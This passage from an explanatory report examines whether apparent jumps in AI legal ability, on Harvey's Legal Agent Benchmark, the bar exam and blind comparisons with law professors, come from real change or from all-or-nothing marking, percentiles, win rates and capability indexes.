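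| A3 | January 2025 | 125 | 18% |
| A4 | July 2025 | 127 | 21% |
| A5 | January 2026 | 147 | 67% |
| B1 | March 2026 | 140 | 50% |
| B2 | May 2026 | 134 | 35% |
| A6 | July 2026 | 150 | 73% |

Plotted by date, the scores of developer A's models rise by 2, 4 and 3 points and then by 46, which looks like the arrival of a new ability. But all eight scores, including those of developer B's models, lie on one smooth curve when plotted against the index. The curve has its midpoint at 140, and each index point adds between 1 and 2.5 percentage points along the whole curve. Developer A's general capability jumped by 20 index points in a single release in January 2026, and skill at lease disputes rose with it. This reading depends on B's models, because without them the firm would have no results between 127 and 147, and a smooth rise and a sudden one would fit A's six scores equally well.

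The smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks because the index is made of test scores. If the lease disputes were one of its benchmarks, a jump in the disputes score would also raise the model's index, moving the model to the right as well as upwards. Leaving the legal test out of the index removes this direct circularity, but a subtler form remains. The fitting program assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a smooth S-curve, and it spaces the models along the axis to fit that assumption as closely as possible. If A5 had suddenly gained an ability that helps with law, coding and mathematics alike, the program would have placed A5 further to the right, and all three curves would still look smooth. An index can therefore be used to detect a jump in law relative to everything else, but not a jump in everything at once.

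The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. A single number also hides real differences between models. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A model trained heavily on legal work would similarly perform above the curve on the lease disputes, and the firm might mistake that for a threshold. The firm can guard against this by rebuilding the index several times, each time without the legal benchmarks and with a different selection of the others, and checking whether performance on the lease disputes still rises smoothly.

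## How all-or-nothing marking turns steady gains into a jump

Even with a sound measure of scale, the shape of the curve depends on how the tester marks the work. A contract review or a tax memo has many small parts, and a marker who gives credit only when every part is right will record almost no success until a model gets nearly all of them right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed how this can make smooth progress look as if an ability had suddenly appeared.

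### From loss to exact answers

Their derivation starts with a family of models that differ in parameter count, N. It assumes that the loss per token falls as a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The exact formula is only for illustration. Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the correct token:

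p(N) = e^(−loss(N)) = e^(−(N/c)^α)

As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and the marker accepts only an exact match, as in the GPT-3 addition test. If the model gets each token right with probability p, whether or not it gets the others right, the probabilities multiply:

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

This step assumes that every token is equally hard and that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true of real models. They keep the approximation because its curves resemble the published cases of emergence, and because the accuracy of GPT-3 models on arithmetic fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

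The table gives p^L, the chance of getting every part right.

| Chance of getting one part right (p) | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts | 60 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.0002% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 4.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 30% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Raising accuracy on each part from 90% to 99% adds nine points to the score on a one-part task and nearly 55 points on a 60-part task. Raising it from 80% to 90% is a slightly larger improvement, but it adds less than 0.2 points on the 60-part task.

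The effect on a chart of performance against scale is less obvious. The next table uses invented figures in which each tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss.

| Parameters | Loss per token | p | All 5 tokens correct | All 20 tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | below 0.001% |
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 61% | 8% | 0.005% |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 0.7% |
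| 100 billion | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 8% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0625 | 94% | 73% | 29% |

The scores for 20-token answers follow the same path as those for 5-token answers, but two rows later. If loss follows a power law, a longer answer delays the climb without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. For the score to rise from 10% to 70%, the loss must fall about 6.5-fold whatever the answer's length, which here takes about 500 times as many parameters. Under the template for change-of-control clauses, the rise had to happen within a tenfold increase in parameters, so this climb would not count as sudden.

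The improvement could still easily look sudden. A tester with only the three smallest models would see scores below 1% on the 20-token task. If the developer's next model had a trillion parameters, its score would jump to 29%. Schaeffer and colleagues list testing too few large models as one cause of apparent emergence, along with the choice of metric and tests too small to detect low success rates.

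We can also estimate p from a score by taking its L-th root. The three largest GPT-3 models scored 0.9, 8.4 and 80.4% on three-digit addition. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, they got a single digit right about 21, 44 and 93% of the time. This estimate is rough, since some sums have four digits and one GPT-3 token can cover several, but it suggests that exact marking exaggerated the jump without creating all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

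### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

In professional work, the parts that must all be right are usually the criteria on a marking sheet. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released a test of this kind, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), on May 6, 2026. It tests agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a file reader. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 criteria written by experts, or about 60 per task. The public set has since grown to 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 criteria, according to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*.

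Each task imitates an assignment from a partner to a junior lawyer. The agent gets an instruction, fifty words long on average, and a folder of documents, some irrelevant, and must produce a finished piece of work such as a memo or a marked-up contract. Another language model then judges whether the work passes or fails each criterion.

One task, like the invented test of 400 contracts, concerns change-of-control clauses, but it requires more than finding them. A fictional buyer is acquiring all of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The agent has a folder with eight important contracts among other papers, including an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. It has to work out which files matter, find the clauses, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

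The marking sheet has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents. Each issue has four to nine criteria on the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. An easy one requires the agent to note in its memo that a licence from a company called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after a change of control. Harder ones require the agent to add up the financial exposure, or to reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently.

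Harvey counts a task as complete only if the work passes every criterion, so a memo that meets 56 of its 57 criteria scores the same as one that meets none. A model's all-pass rate is the share of tasks it completes.

Harvey has a commercial interest in how people measure legal AI. Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist writing on LawNext, does not think this makes the benchmark unreliable, but he points out that a vendor's team chose what counts as good legal work.

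### Sixty criteria, but an exponent of 34

Harvey also keeps a private set of 120 tasks that model developers cannot access. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranks 44 models on this set as of November 19 and gives the criterion pass rate alongside the all-pass rate for eight of them. Two language models judge all the work, and Vals AI averages their results. The last two columns of the table are this report's calculations from the published criterion pass rates.

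| Model | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate | Predicted by p^60 | Predicted by p^34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10% | 28% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% | 9% | 26% |
| Wonder | 96.0% | 23.8% | 9% | 25% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | 7% | 22% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% | 7% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.3% | 19.6% | 6% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.8% | 17.5% | 4% | 16% |
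| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 4% | 15% |

Gemini 4 Argon is less than two points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on single criteria and nearly eleven points ahead on whole tasks. All-or-nothing marking therefore magnifies differences as the formula predicts, but independent errors across 60 criteria would give all-pass rates far below the real ones. An exponent of about 34 comes within four points for all eight models. (The 60 is an average for the public tasks, and the private ones may differ somewhat.)

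With that exponent, a model that satisfied 90% of criteria would complete about 3% of tasks. At 95% it would complete 17%, at 98% half and at 99% about 71%. Grupen and his co-authors recall that scores on coding benchmarks showed a "step-function improvement" at about the time Harvey's engineers noticed a change in their own work, and they want LAB to make progress in law equally visible. On the fitted curve, LAB scores would also jump if models went from satisfying 95% of criteria to satisfying 99%.

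How quickly that could happen depends on how fast errors become rarer. To go from passing 10% of tasks to passing 70% on this curve, a model has to cut its share of failed criteria from about 6.5% to 1%. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of LAB, described in *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. In that version, GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, failed 9.4% of criteria at its highest setting, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, failed 6.2%. The share of failed criteria fell by about a third in two months, and the all-pass rate rose from 8.6% to 15.0%. If errors kept falling at that pace, the climb from 10% to 70% would take about nine months. This estimate rests on only two models, but it shows that the climb could be fast without any change in the rate of improvement.

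The figures for 90, 98 and 99% are extrapolations, because the eight models' scores span less than two points. The formula also relates two scores from the same test and includes no measure of scale, so the criterion pass rate itself could still have jumped from one model to the next. A tester would have to plot that rate against scale to find out.

### Why clustered failures lower the exponent

The exponent is below 60 because failures are not spread evenly across tasks. Suppose a model writes 100 reports, each marked on 60 criteria, and passes 96% of the criteria overall. It fails 240 of the 6,000 criteria, an average of 2.4 per report. If the failures are spread at random, only about nine reports have none, since 0.96^60 ≈ 0.09. Suppose instead that half the reports are on easy topics, where the model passes 99% of criteria, and half are on hard ones, where it passes 93%. The average is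 still 96%, but about 28 reports are perfect, nearly all of them on easy topics, and the exponent that fits this result is about 31. In the extreme case, the model fails every criterion in four reports and none in the other 96, and the exponent is 1.

Failures also cluster within a task. An agent that never opens the Pinnacle licence fails every criterion that depends on it, so the 57 criteria for the nine issues in the Crestview memo are only partly independent. *RRSI* (2026), which tests a way of improving harnesses on 160 LAB tasks, counts a missing file as a failure on every criterion for that file.

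The number of criteria also varies, from 20 to 100 per task in *RRSI*. Tasks with fewer criteria are much easier to pass in full, which raises the average all-pass rate. If the number of criteria were spread evenly over that range and errors were independent, a model with Gemini 4 Argon's criterion pass rate would complete about 15% of tasks instead of 10%. This variation would then explain only part of the gap between 10% and the actual 27%.

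A larger experiment shows how much the clustering of failures matters. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) ran ten combinations of model and harness on all 1,251 tasks then in the public set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a standard harness passed 82.8% of criteria and completed 11.8% of tasks. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini, in a harness that Geng and Liu built for legal work, passed 82.0% of criteria but completed only 3.4% of tasks. Sonnet completed about three and a half times as many tasks with nearly the same pass rate on criteria, so its failures must have been concentrated in fewer tasks. When Geng and Liu moved Sonnet to the legal harness, it passed 90.2% of criteria but completed only two more tasks, because most of the additional criteria it passed were in tasks where it still failed others.

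Geng and Liu conclude from such results that completion "stalls" as models get stronger and that the bottleneck is "systemic rather than a matter of model scale". A low all-pass rate is weak evidence for this. When a model meets around 80% of criteria, p^L is close to zero and almost flat, so steady improvement would also look like a stall. Sonnet's result is better evidence, because a gain of seven points should have been visible at 90% of criteria.

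The exponents in this experiment range from about 10 to 21, well below 34. With two of the models, the legal harness met about 90% of criteria and completed 11 to 12% of tasks. At that rate, the curve fitted to the Vals AI results gives 3%. The tasks, harnesses and judges all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them, and the exponent for legal work is not fixed at 34. It may rise as models improve, since a weak model completes mostly the easiest tasks. If it reached 60, a model that met 99% of criteria would complete 55% of tasks instead of 71%.

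The exponents are much smaller on a test with fewer criteria per question. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 questions about US law, with an average of 9.4 criteria per question. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points and met every criterion on 42.9% of the questions. The weakest earned 68.0% of the points and met every criterion on 12.6% of the questions. The exponents for the thirteen models lie between about 5 and 7, again below the number of criteria. The comparison is inexact because some criteria carry more weight than others and an invalid citation fails the whole answer.

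### Versions of the benchmark that do not share a scale

The apparent steep rise in published LAB all-pass rates during 2026 can't be read as a single trend, because the three organisations run different versions of the test. In May, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported 7.1% for the best model. In July, Harvey (2026) reported 11.7% for Claude Opus 5, and Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported 14.2% for Claude Fable 5. By November, the leading model in Vals AI's results had 27.1%.

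| Version | Judges | Condition for completing a task | Best all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May 2026 | Models from several families, averaged | Every criterion | 7.1% |
| Artificial Analysis 1.0, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Every criterion, in a file with the exact name requested | 14.2% |
| Vals AI 1.1, November 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged | Every criterion | 27.1% |
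| Artificial Analysis 1.1, late 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged | Every criterion, and no invented statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance | 20.8% |

The harnesses differ too. Vals AI uses Harvey's harness with its own fixes, while Artificial Analysis built a different one for its July version. Between versions, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have satisfied. Vals AI also changed how it calculates the criterion pass rate, which raised that figure without affecting the all-pass rate. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both warn against comparing their old scores with their new ones, and Vals AI also warns against comparing its scores with those of Artificial Analysis.

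The same model can therefore score very differently on different versions of the test. Qwen 4 Max completes 21.3% of tasks in Vals AI's version and 9.4% in Artificial Analysis's current version. The two versions can also rank models differently. Wonder Full, a Meta model, is seven points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at Vals AI and two points behind it at Artificial Analysis. The check for invented statements probably accounts for much of this reversal, since Wonder Full's work contains about ten times as many serious invented statements as Astra's. Under all-or-nothing marking, a model that fails a single added requirement gets no credit for the task, even if it meets all the others.

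Detecting a jump in legal ability therefore requires both rates for every model, all from the same version of the test. An all-pass rate alone shows how often a model got everything right and "not how close it came", as Mercor puts it.

### Whether a near miss is worth anything

Harvey defends its marking rule by arguing that lawyers have little use for incomplete work. Grupen and colleagues write that a report finding eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete". A missed risk could change the price of the deal, force the team to redo its analysis before closing or become a problem afterwards.

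This argument is persuasive for missing risks, because a reader can't see what a memo leaves out. A partner can check a doubtful figure against the contract the memo cites, but to find out whether the memo has left out a contract, the partner has to go through the folder again, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Drozdov and colleagues adopted the same rule independently of Harvey, and their results suggest that failed answers usually lack something important. In about 41% of failures, the model missed at least one of the highest-weighted criteria, which cover the central legal conclusion. Many lower-weighted criteria still required a particular statute or controlling case.

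The argument about eight risks in ten does not fully justify the all-or-nothing rule. A memo that misses two risks entirely fails many criteria, but the rule also gives no credit to a memo that meets 56 of 57 criteria (98%). The failed criterion may concern a severity rating or a choice of format, since Harvey's criteria include both. The lawyers who wrote Drozdov and colleagues' questions judged every criterion necessary for a correct answer. Harvey, by contrast, describes its criteria as what a partner or client would scrutinise, and a partner may well scrutinise a detail that takes only a minute to correct.

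Harvey has treated partial success as useful in other tests. Its first public benchmark, presented in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Harvey, 2024), gave points for each requirement met and deducted points for errors such as invented facts. The score was meant to show what percentage of a lawyer-quality product the model had completed. Two months before LAB appeared, Toulme (2026) described Harvey's legal research test in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* and wrote that "many partly correct answers are still helpful". Slightly faulty analysis that cites the main cases still gives a lawyer a head start, and in Harvey's experience answers became unhelpful only when they met less than about 60% of the criteria.

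Each position is reasonable for a different use. A lawyer who will continue the research can use a 70% answer, but a client who will act on a memo as it stands needs a complete one. LAB falls between these uses because Harvey expects lawyers to delegate the work to agents and then review it. Geng and Liu consider their system already useful for producing drafts to review, although it completes only a minority of tasks.

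Usefulness can therefore jump while the ability grows steadily, as it did for the firm with the 98% rule. On the fitted curve, a model that improved from meeting 95% of criteria to 98% and then 99.7% would go from completing 17% of tasks to 50% and then 90%. A client who wants finished memos would see a real change, but that change would not be evidence that the model had acquired a new kind of legal reasoning.

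The benefit to a law firm could come later than the rise in the all-pass rate, and more abruptly. At 27%, more than one report in four is perfect, but a lawyer has to check them all to find out which. Unless the agent or some quick test can identify the perfect reports, the firm saves no review time at 27% and perhaps none at 50%. It saves that time only when the rate is high enough for the partners to stop checking.

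For some legal work, it is hard to decide what the parts are. In *LegalBench2*, Guha (2026) names LAB among the benchmarks that treat legal quality as binary and objective. He argues that much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. A memo could meet all 57 criteria and still advise the board to take the weaker of two sensible courses.

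## Pass marks, percentiles and comparisons with professionals

A criterion pass rate means little to people outside the field, so developers and journalists often compare models with humans instead. They report that a model passed the bar exam, beat 90% of candidates or wrote answers that professors preferred. These comparisons can make steady gains look like jumps, even when the marker has given partial credit.

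### Passing the bar exam

Most US states let people practise law only after they pass a bar exam. Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which lasts 12 hours and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, and the rest come from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a supplied file. A strong result on one part can make up for a weak one on another. Each state sets its own pass mark, from 260 points in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona.

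In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave GPT-3.5 the multiple-choice part of the exam. With the best prompt it scored 50.3%, about twice the rate of guessing, and reached a passing rate in two subjects, evidence and torts. They expected a language model to pass this part within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so about three months later. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports average accuracies of 34.2% for GPT-3, 45.1% for GPT-3.5, 49.2% for ChatGPT and 75.7% for GPT-4, compared with about 68% for human candidates. The change from fail to pass was abrupt, but people who followed the raw scores had predicted it.

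Katz and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the written parts of the July 2022 exam. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, agreed on marks out of six. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the practical tasks, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 and 2.8.

| Part of the exam | Maximum | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 116 | 157 |
| Essays | 120 | 60 | 84 |
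| Practical tasks | 80 | 37 | 56 |
| Total | 400 | 213 | 297 |

GPT-4's total would have passed in every state that uses the exam, and ChatGPT's in none. A model with 259 points would also have failed everywhere, despite being much closer to passing than ChatGPT. The written parts carry 200 points, so raising the average mark on them from 4.0 to 4.1 out of six adds about 3.3 points. That small gain would lift a model from 268 points to 271, turning a fail into a pass in a state that requires 270. A chart of passes and fails would show the same abrupt change for those three points as for the 84 points between ChatGPT and GPT-4.

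The written marks are the least certain part of GPT-4's total. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly but objected to how Katz and colleagues marked the essays. Official examiners use a detailed scoring guide, train for the task and first mark 30 sample essays blind to agree on a standard. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with published "good" answers whose marks are unknown, and knew they were marking a model's work. They also gave GPT-4 each question in parts, because this produced more detailed answers.

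Katz and colleagues tried to mark GPT-4's written answers conservatively, and peers who read a selection of the answers gave equal or higher marks. Martínez accepts that the marks would have to be very wrong for GPT-4 to have failed. GPT-4 had 157 points from multiple choice, so it needed an average of only 3.4 out of six on the written parts to reach 270.

### The same score at the 90th percentile and the 45th

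OpenAI said GPT-4 had scored "around the top 10% of test takers" on the bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10%. A percentile is the share of a reference group that scored lower. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles for total scores, and OpenAI did not explain how it had calculated its figure. Martínez found that the figure roughly matches a chart of results from the February 2019 exam in Illinois.

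Most February candidates have already failed the exam in July, so they are easier to beat. GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile of July candidates in Illinois. Martínez then estimated its percentile among first-time candidates. He assumed their scores follow a bell curve, took the average (287.6 points) from official data and worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. This put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile.

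To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified, Martínez removed everyone below 270 points. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, and 62% score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore beat 31 out of every 69 successful candidates, which puts it at the 45th percentile. (His abstract gives the 48th.) On the written parts alone, it was at the 42nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 15th among those who passed. The researchers behind the original test reject his lower estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

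The choice of reference group also determines where a series of models appears to jump. Suppose that six successive models score 220, 250, 280, 310, 340 and 370 points, a gain of 30 each time. Martínez's conversion tables give these percentiles:

| Score | February candidates | July candidates | First-time candidates | Those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 250 | 26 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
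| 280 | 73 | 48 | 41 | 15 |
| 310 | 94 | 82 | 74 | 62 |
| 340 | above 99 | 99 | 93 | 90 |
| 370 | above 99 | above 99 | 99 | 99 |

The third model appears to make the breakthrough when the models are ranked against February candidates, rising 47 percentile points. When they are ranked against those who passed, the fourth model makes an equally large jump, and the first two look equally weak although they are 30 points apart.

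Percentiles rise fastest where candidates are most crowded, because each extra point overtakes more people. For a bell curve,

percentile = 100 × Φ((x − μ) / σ)

where x is the score, μ the average, σ the standard deviation (a measure of spread) and Φ(z) the share of people who score less than z standard deviations above the average. Martínez's figures for first-time candidates imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. One extra point near the average overtakes about 1.1% of candidates, while one extra point at 220 overtakes less than 0.2%.

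Small changes in the test can therefore move a model far up or down the ranking. When Martínez gave GPT-4 only a bare instruction to answer, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. Better instructions and worked examples raised the same model's score to 79.5%. This moved GPT-4 from the 48th to the 82nd percentile on this part among people who had passed the exam.

Percentile gains are also hard to compare between exams, because each exam has different candidates and a percentile point represents a different amount of improvement on each. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 was 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the bar exam and 40 above it on the LSAT, a law school entrance test. This doesn't show that legal knowledge improved twice as much as the reasoning that the LSAT tests.

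The improvement on the bar exam was large even before any conversion of the scores. GPT-4 scored 84 points higher than ChatGPT, which is about 2.4 standard deviations of first-time candidates' scores.

### Win rates

Many professional tasks have no pass mark, so testers use blind comparisons with human work, as OpenAI does in GDPval. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert judge prefers its answer. The standard way to relate win rates to quality is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength, s:

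P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Plotted against the difference in strength between two competitors, the win rate follows another S-shaped logistic curve, with equally strong competitors each winning half the time. Suppose a law firm compares memos from seven successive models with memos from its junior lawyers. The first model is three units weaker than the lawyers, and each new model gains one unit. The models win 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95% of comparisons. A one-unit gain adds 23 percentage points to the win rate in the middle of the series and seven at either end.

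The formula also works in reverse, so a win rate of w corresponds to a gap in strength of ln(w / (1 − w)). On GDPval, GPT-5 gained about 1.5 units of strength over GPT-4o, and GPT-5.2 gained about 1.3 over GPT-5, even though the second step was larger in win rate, at more than 30 points. The strength figures are approximate because GDPval counts ties as wins. The win rate therefore exaggerates the size of GPT-5.2's improvement, but progress may still have sped up, since GPT-5.2 made its gain in much less time.

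### Law professors who preferred AI answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind comparison in contract law. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools, who all teach from the same casebook, submitted questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, ten each on cases and statutes, doctrine, hypothetical facts and policy. One question involves someone who promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz and tries to withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway there.

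Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written, with instructions to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research if they could. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM runs largely on the same model as Gemini 2.5 Pro but could consult the casebook. The researchers told both systems to write answers about as long as the professors'.

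The professors then read 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers and chose from each pair the one they would rather give a student. In pairs with one human and one AI answer, they preferred the AI answer 75.3% of the time. Each of the 16 professors chose AI answers more often than human ones, and the AI systems did about equally well on all four kinds of question.

The professors could also flag an answer as so poor that it would harm a student's learning. On average, they flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of human ones, but individual professors' rates ranged from 1% to nearly 40%. Such an answer might confuse a student, but the study did not examine whether it would harm a client.

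A win rate of 75.3% corresponds to a gap in strength of about 1.1 units, but the professors varied widely. The weakest won 3% of comparisons with the AI systems, and the strongest won 51%. If a new model were one unit stronger than those systems, its win rate would rise from 49% to about 72% against the strongest professor, but only from 97% to 99% against the weakest. Whether the new model looked like a breakthrough would depend on which professor it was compared with.

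A single number for strength is also a simplification. Gemini and NotebookLM won 75.9% and 74.8% of their comparisons with professors, so the formula predicts a nearly even contest between them, but the judges preferred Gemini's answer about 60% of the time.

The study compared AI answers with what professors write in about three minutes, not with what they could produce with more time and research. It did not test longer tutoring conversations or whether students learn more from AI answers. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that how to use such tools to improve learning is still an open question. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part, and those at the highest-ranked schools were over-represented. Longer answers tended to win, but differences in length and style explained only part of the AI systems'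 advantage.

The study also doesn't show whether AI overtook professors suddenly. The human judges saw only two systems, both built on the same model. To rank nine more, Salinas and colleagues used another language model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge, after checking that it agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did. Every AI system beat the professors' average, including the lowest-ranked, an older model called Gemini 2.0 Flash. To find out how models passed that average, researchers would need to test weaker models that fall below it.

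### What to report beside a threshold

A report that a model has passed an exam or beaten professionals should also include the model's raw score, its distance from the pass mark, the reference group and the uncertainty. For GPT-4, that means 297 points out of 400, 27 above the usual pass mark of 270, and about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates.

The uncertainty is large even for the multiple-choice part. If the 200 questions are a random sample of those the examiners might have set, GPT-4's accuracy of 75.7% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. That corresponds to roughly ten exam points, so GPT-4 could be anywhere from about the 57th to the 90th percentile of first-time candidates on this part.

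The choice of examiner adds further uncertainty to marks for written work. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 examiners marked each of 15 scripts on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. In a 1968 study, 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and the average of all 17 professors' marks had a reliability of 0.96. By the standard formula for averaging independent markers, about seven such professors would be needed to reach 0.9.

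Examiners also have to decide which errors to penalise, and how many times. German exam law requires them to accept any defensible, consistently argued solution, even if it differs from the model answer. It also forbids them from penalising an error again in later steps that went wrong only because of it. A candidate who wrongly concludes that a contract exists should still get credit for correctly working out the resulting damages. On a checklist written for one particular solution, the same answer could fail several criteria. Nagl found no study that had tested whether automatic markers handle alternative solutions or follow-on errors properly.

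Automatic marking may also be too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a test in which models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes. GPT-4o then marked their work using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave much higher marks than the examining committee, especially for logic and the use of legal provisions, and missed many of the weaknesses the committee found. Replacing the committee with GPT-4o could therefore turn a model's narrow fail into a pass.

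## Rescoring the same answers with partial credit or probabilities

A jump in a published score may come from the model or from the marking. The most direct test is to re-mark the models' existing answers under a different rule and plot the new scores against the same measure of scale. If the jump disappears, it was a metric artefact, meaning that the scoring rule produced it while the underlying quality changed gradually. If the jump remains, the original marking rule cannot be the whole cause. The test takes little compute because nobody has to run the models again, but it requires the stored answers, sometimes the probabilities behind them, and a second metric that measures the ability in question. Much of the dispute since 2023 has been about whether the second metric does measure that ability.

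### Counting wrong digits

Schaeffer and colleagues ran this check on GPT-3's arithmetic. At the time, OpenAI's public interface offered four sizes of the model, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They scored the answers by exact match and then by token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. If the right answer is 9724 and each digit is a token, 9714 and 972 each have a distance of 1, and 1358 has a distance of 4.

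For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, the expected distance is roughly

distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

so it falls in proportion to the error rate, while the exact-match score follows p^L. In the invented model family that illustrated all-or-nothing marking, the three smallest models got fewer than 1% of 20-token answers right. Their average number of wrong tokens nevertheless fell from 12.6 to 7.9 and then 4.4.

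The GPT-3 results had the same pattern. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the models got larger, while the edit distance between the same answers and the correct ones fell steadily.

Berti and colleagues dispute that the jump "evaporates". They object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that gives 2724 for 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is 7,000 too low. They also object to a second graph, for which Schaeffer's group generated more test problems and plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy on the longer answers still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model size, but the logarithmic axis makes that rise look small and the curve look smooth.

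The first objection limits what the experiment can show. Because edit distance measures how many digits a model gets right, the result is evidence that accuracy on single digits grew more gradually than accuracy on whole sums, but not that the answers became steadily more useful. The second objection is correct about the size of the rise, but the formula predicts a steep rise in exact matches when accuracy on single digits improves steadily. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so, as in the original addition test, the results don't show how smooth the improvement was.

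### Two metrics behind most of the reported cases

To find out how common such artefacts are, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Its tasks use 39 preferred metrics between them. Jason Wei had labelled the emergent cases by hand, and these appeared under only four of the metrics. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of them:

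- multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise
- exact string match, which is 1 if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise

The two standard examples of emergence, MMLU and GPT-3's addition, use the same kinds of marking.

The 92% figure is suggestive, but it needs a base rate. If most BIG-Bench tasks used one of these two metrics, most jumps would appear under them even if the metrics had nothing to do with it. Rescoring individual tasks is a better test. Schaeffer's group could do this for LaMDA, a Google model family, because BIG-Bench had published its outputs. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and recalculated the results with the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. For one question it is

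Brier score = Σ (yⱼ − qⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the options, qⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The result is then averaged over all questions. Lower is better: a model that is certain and right scores 0, and one that is certain and wrong scores 2. Under this metric, LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

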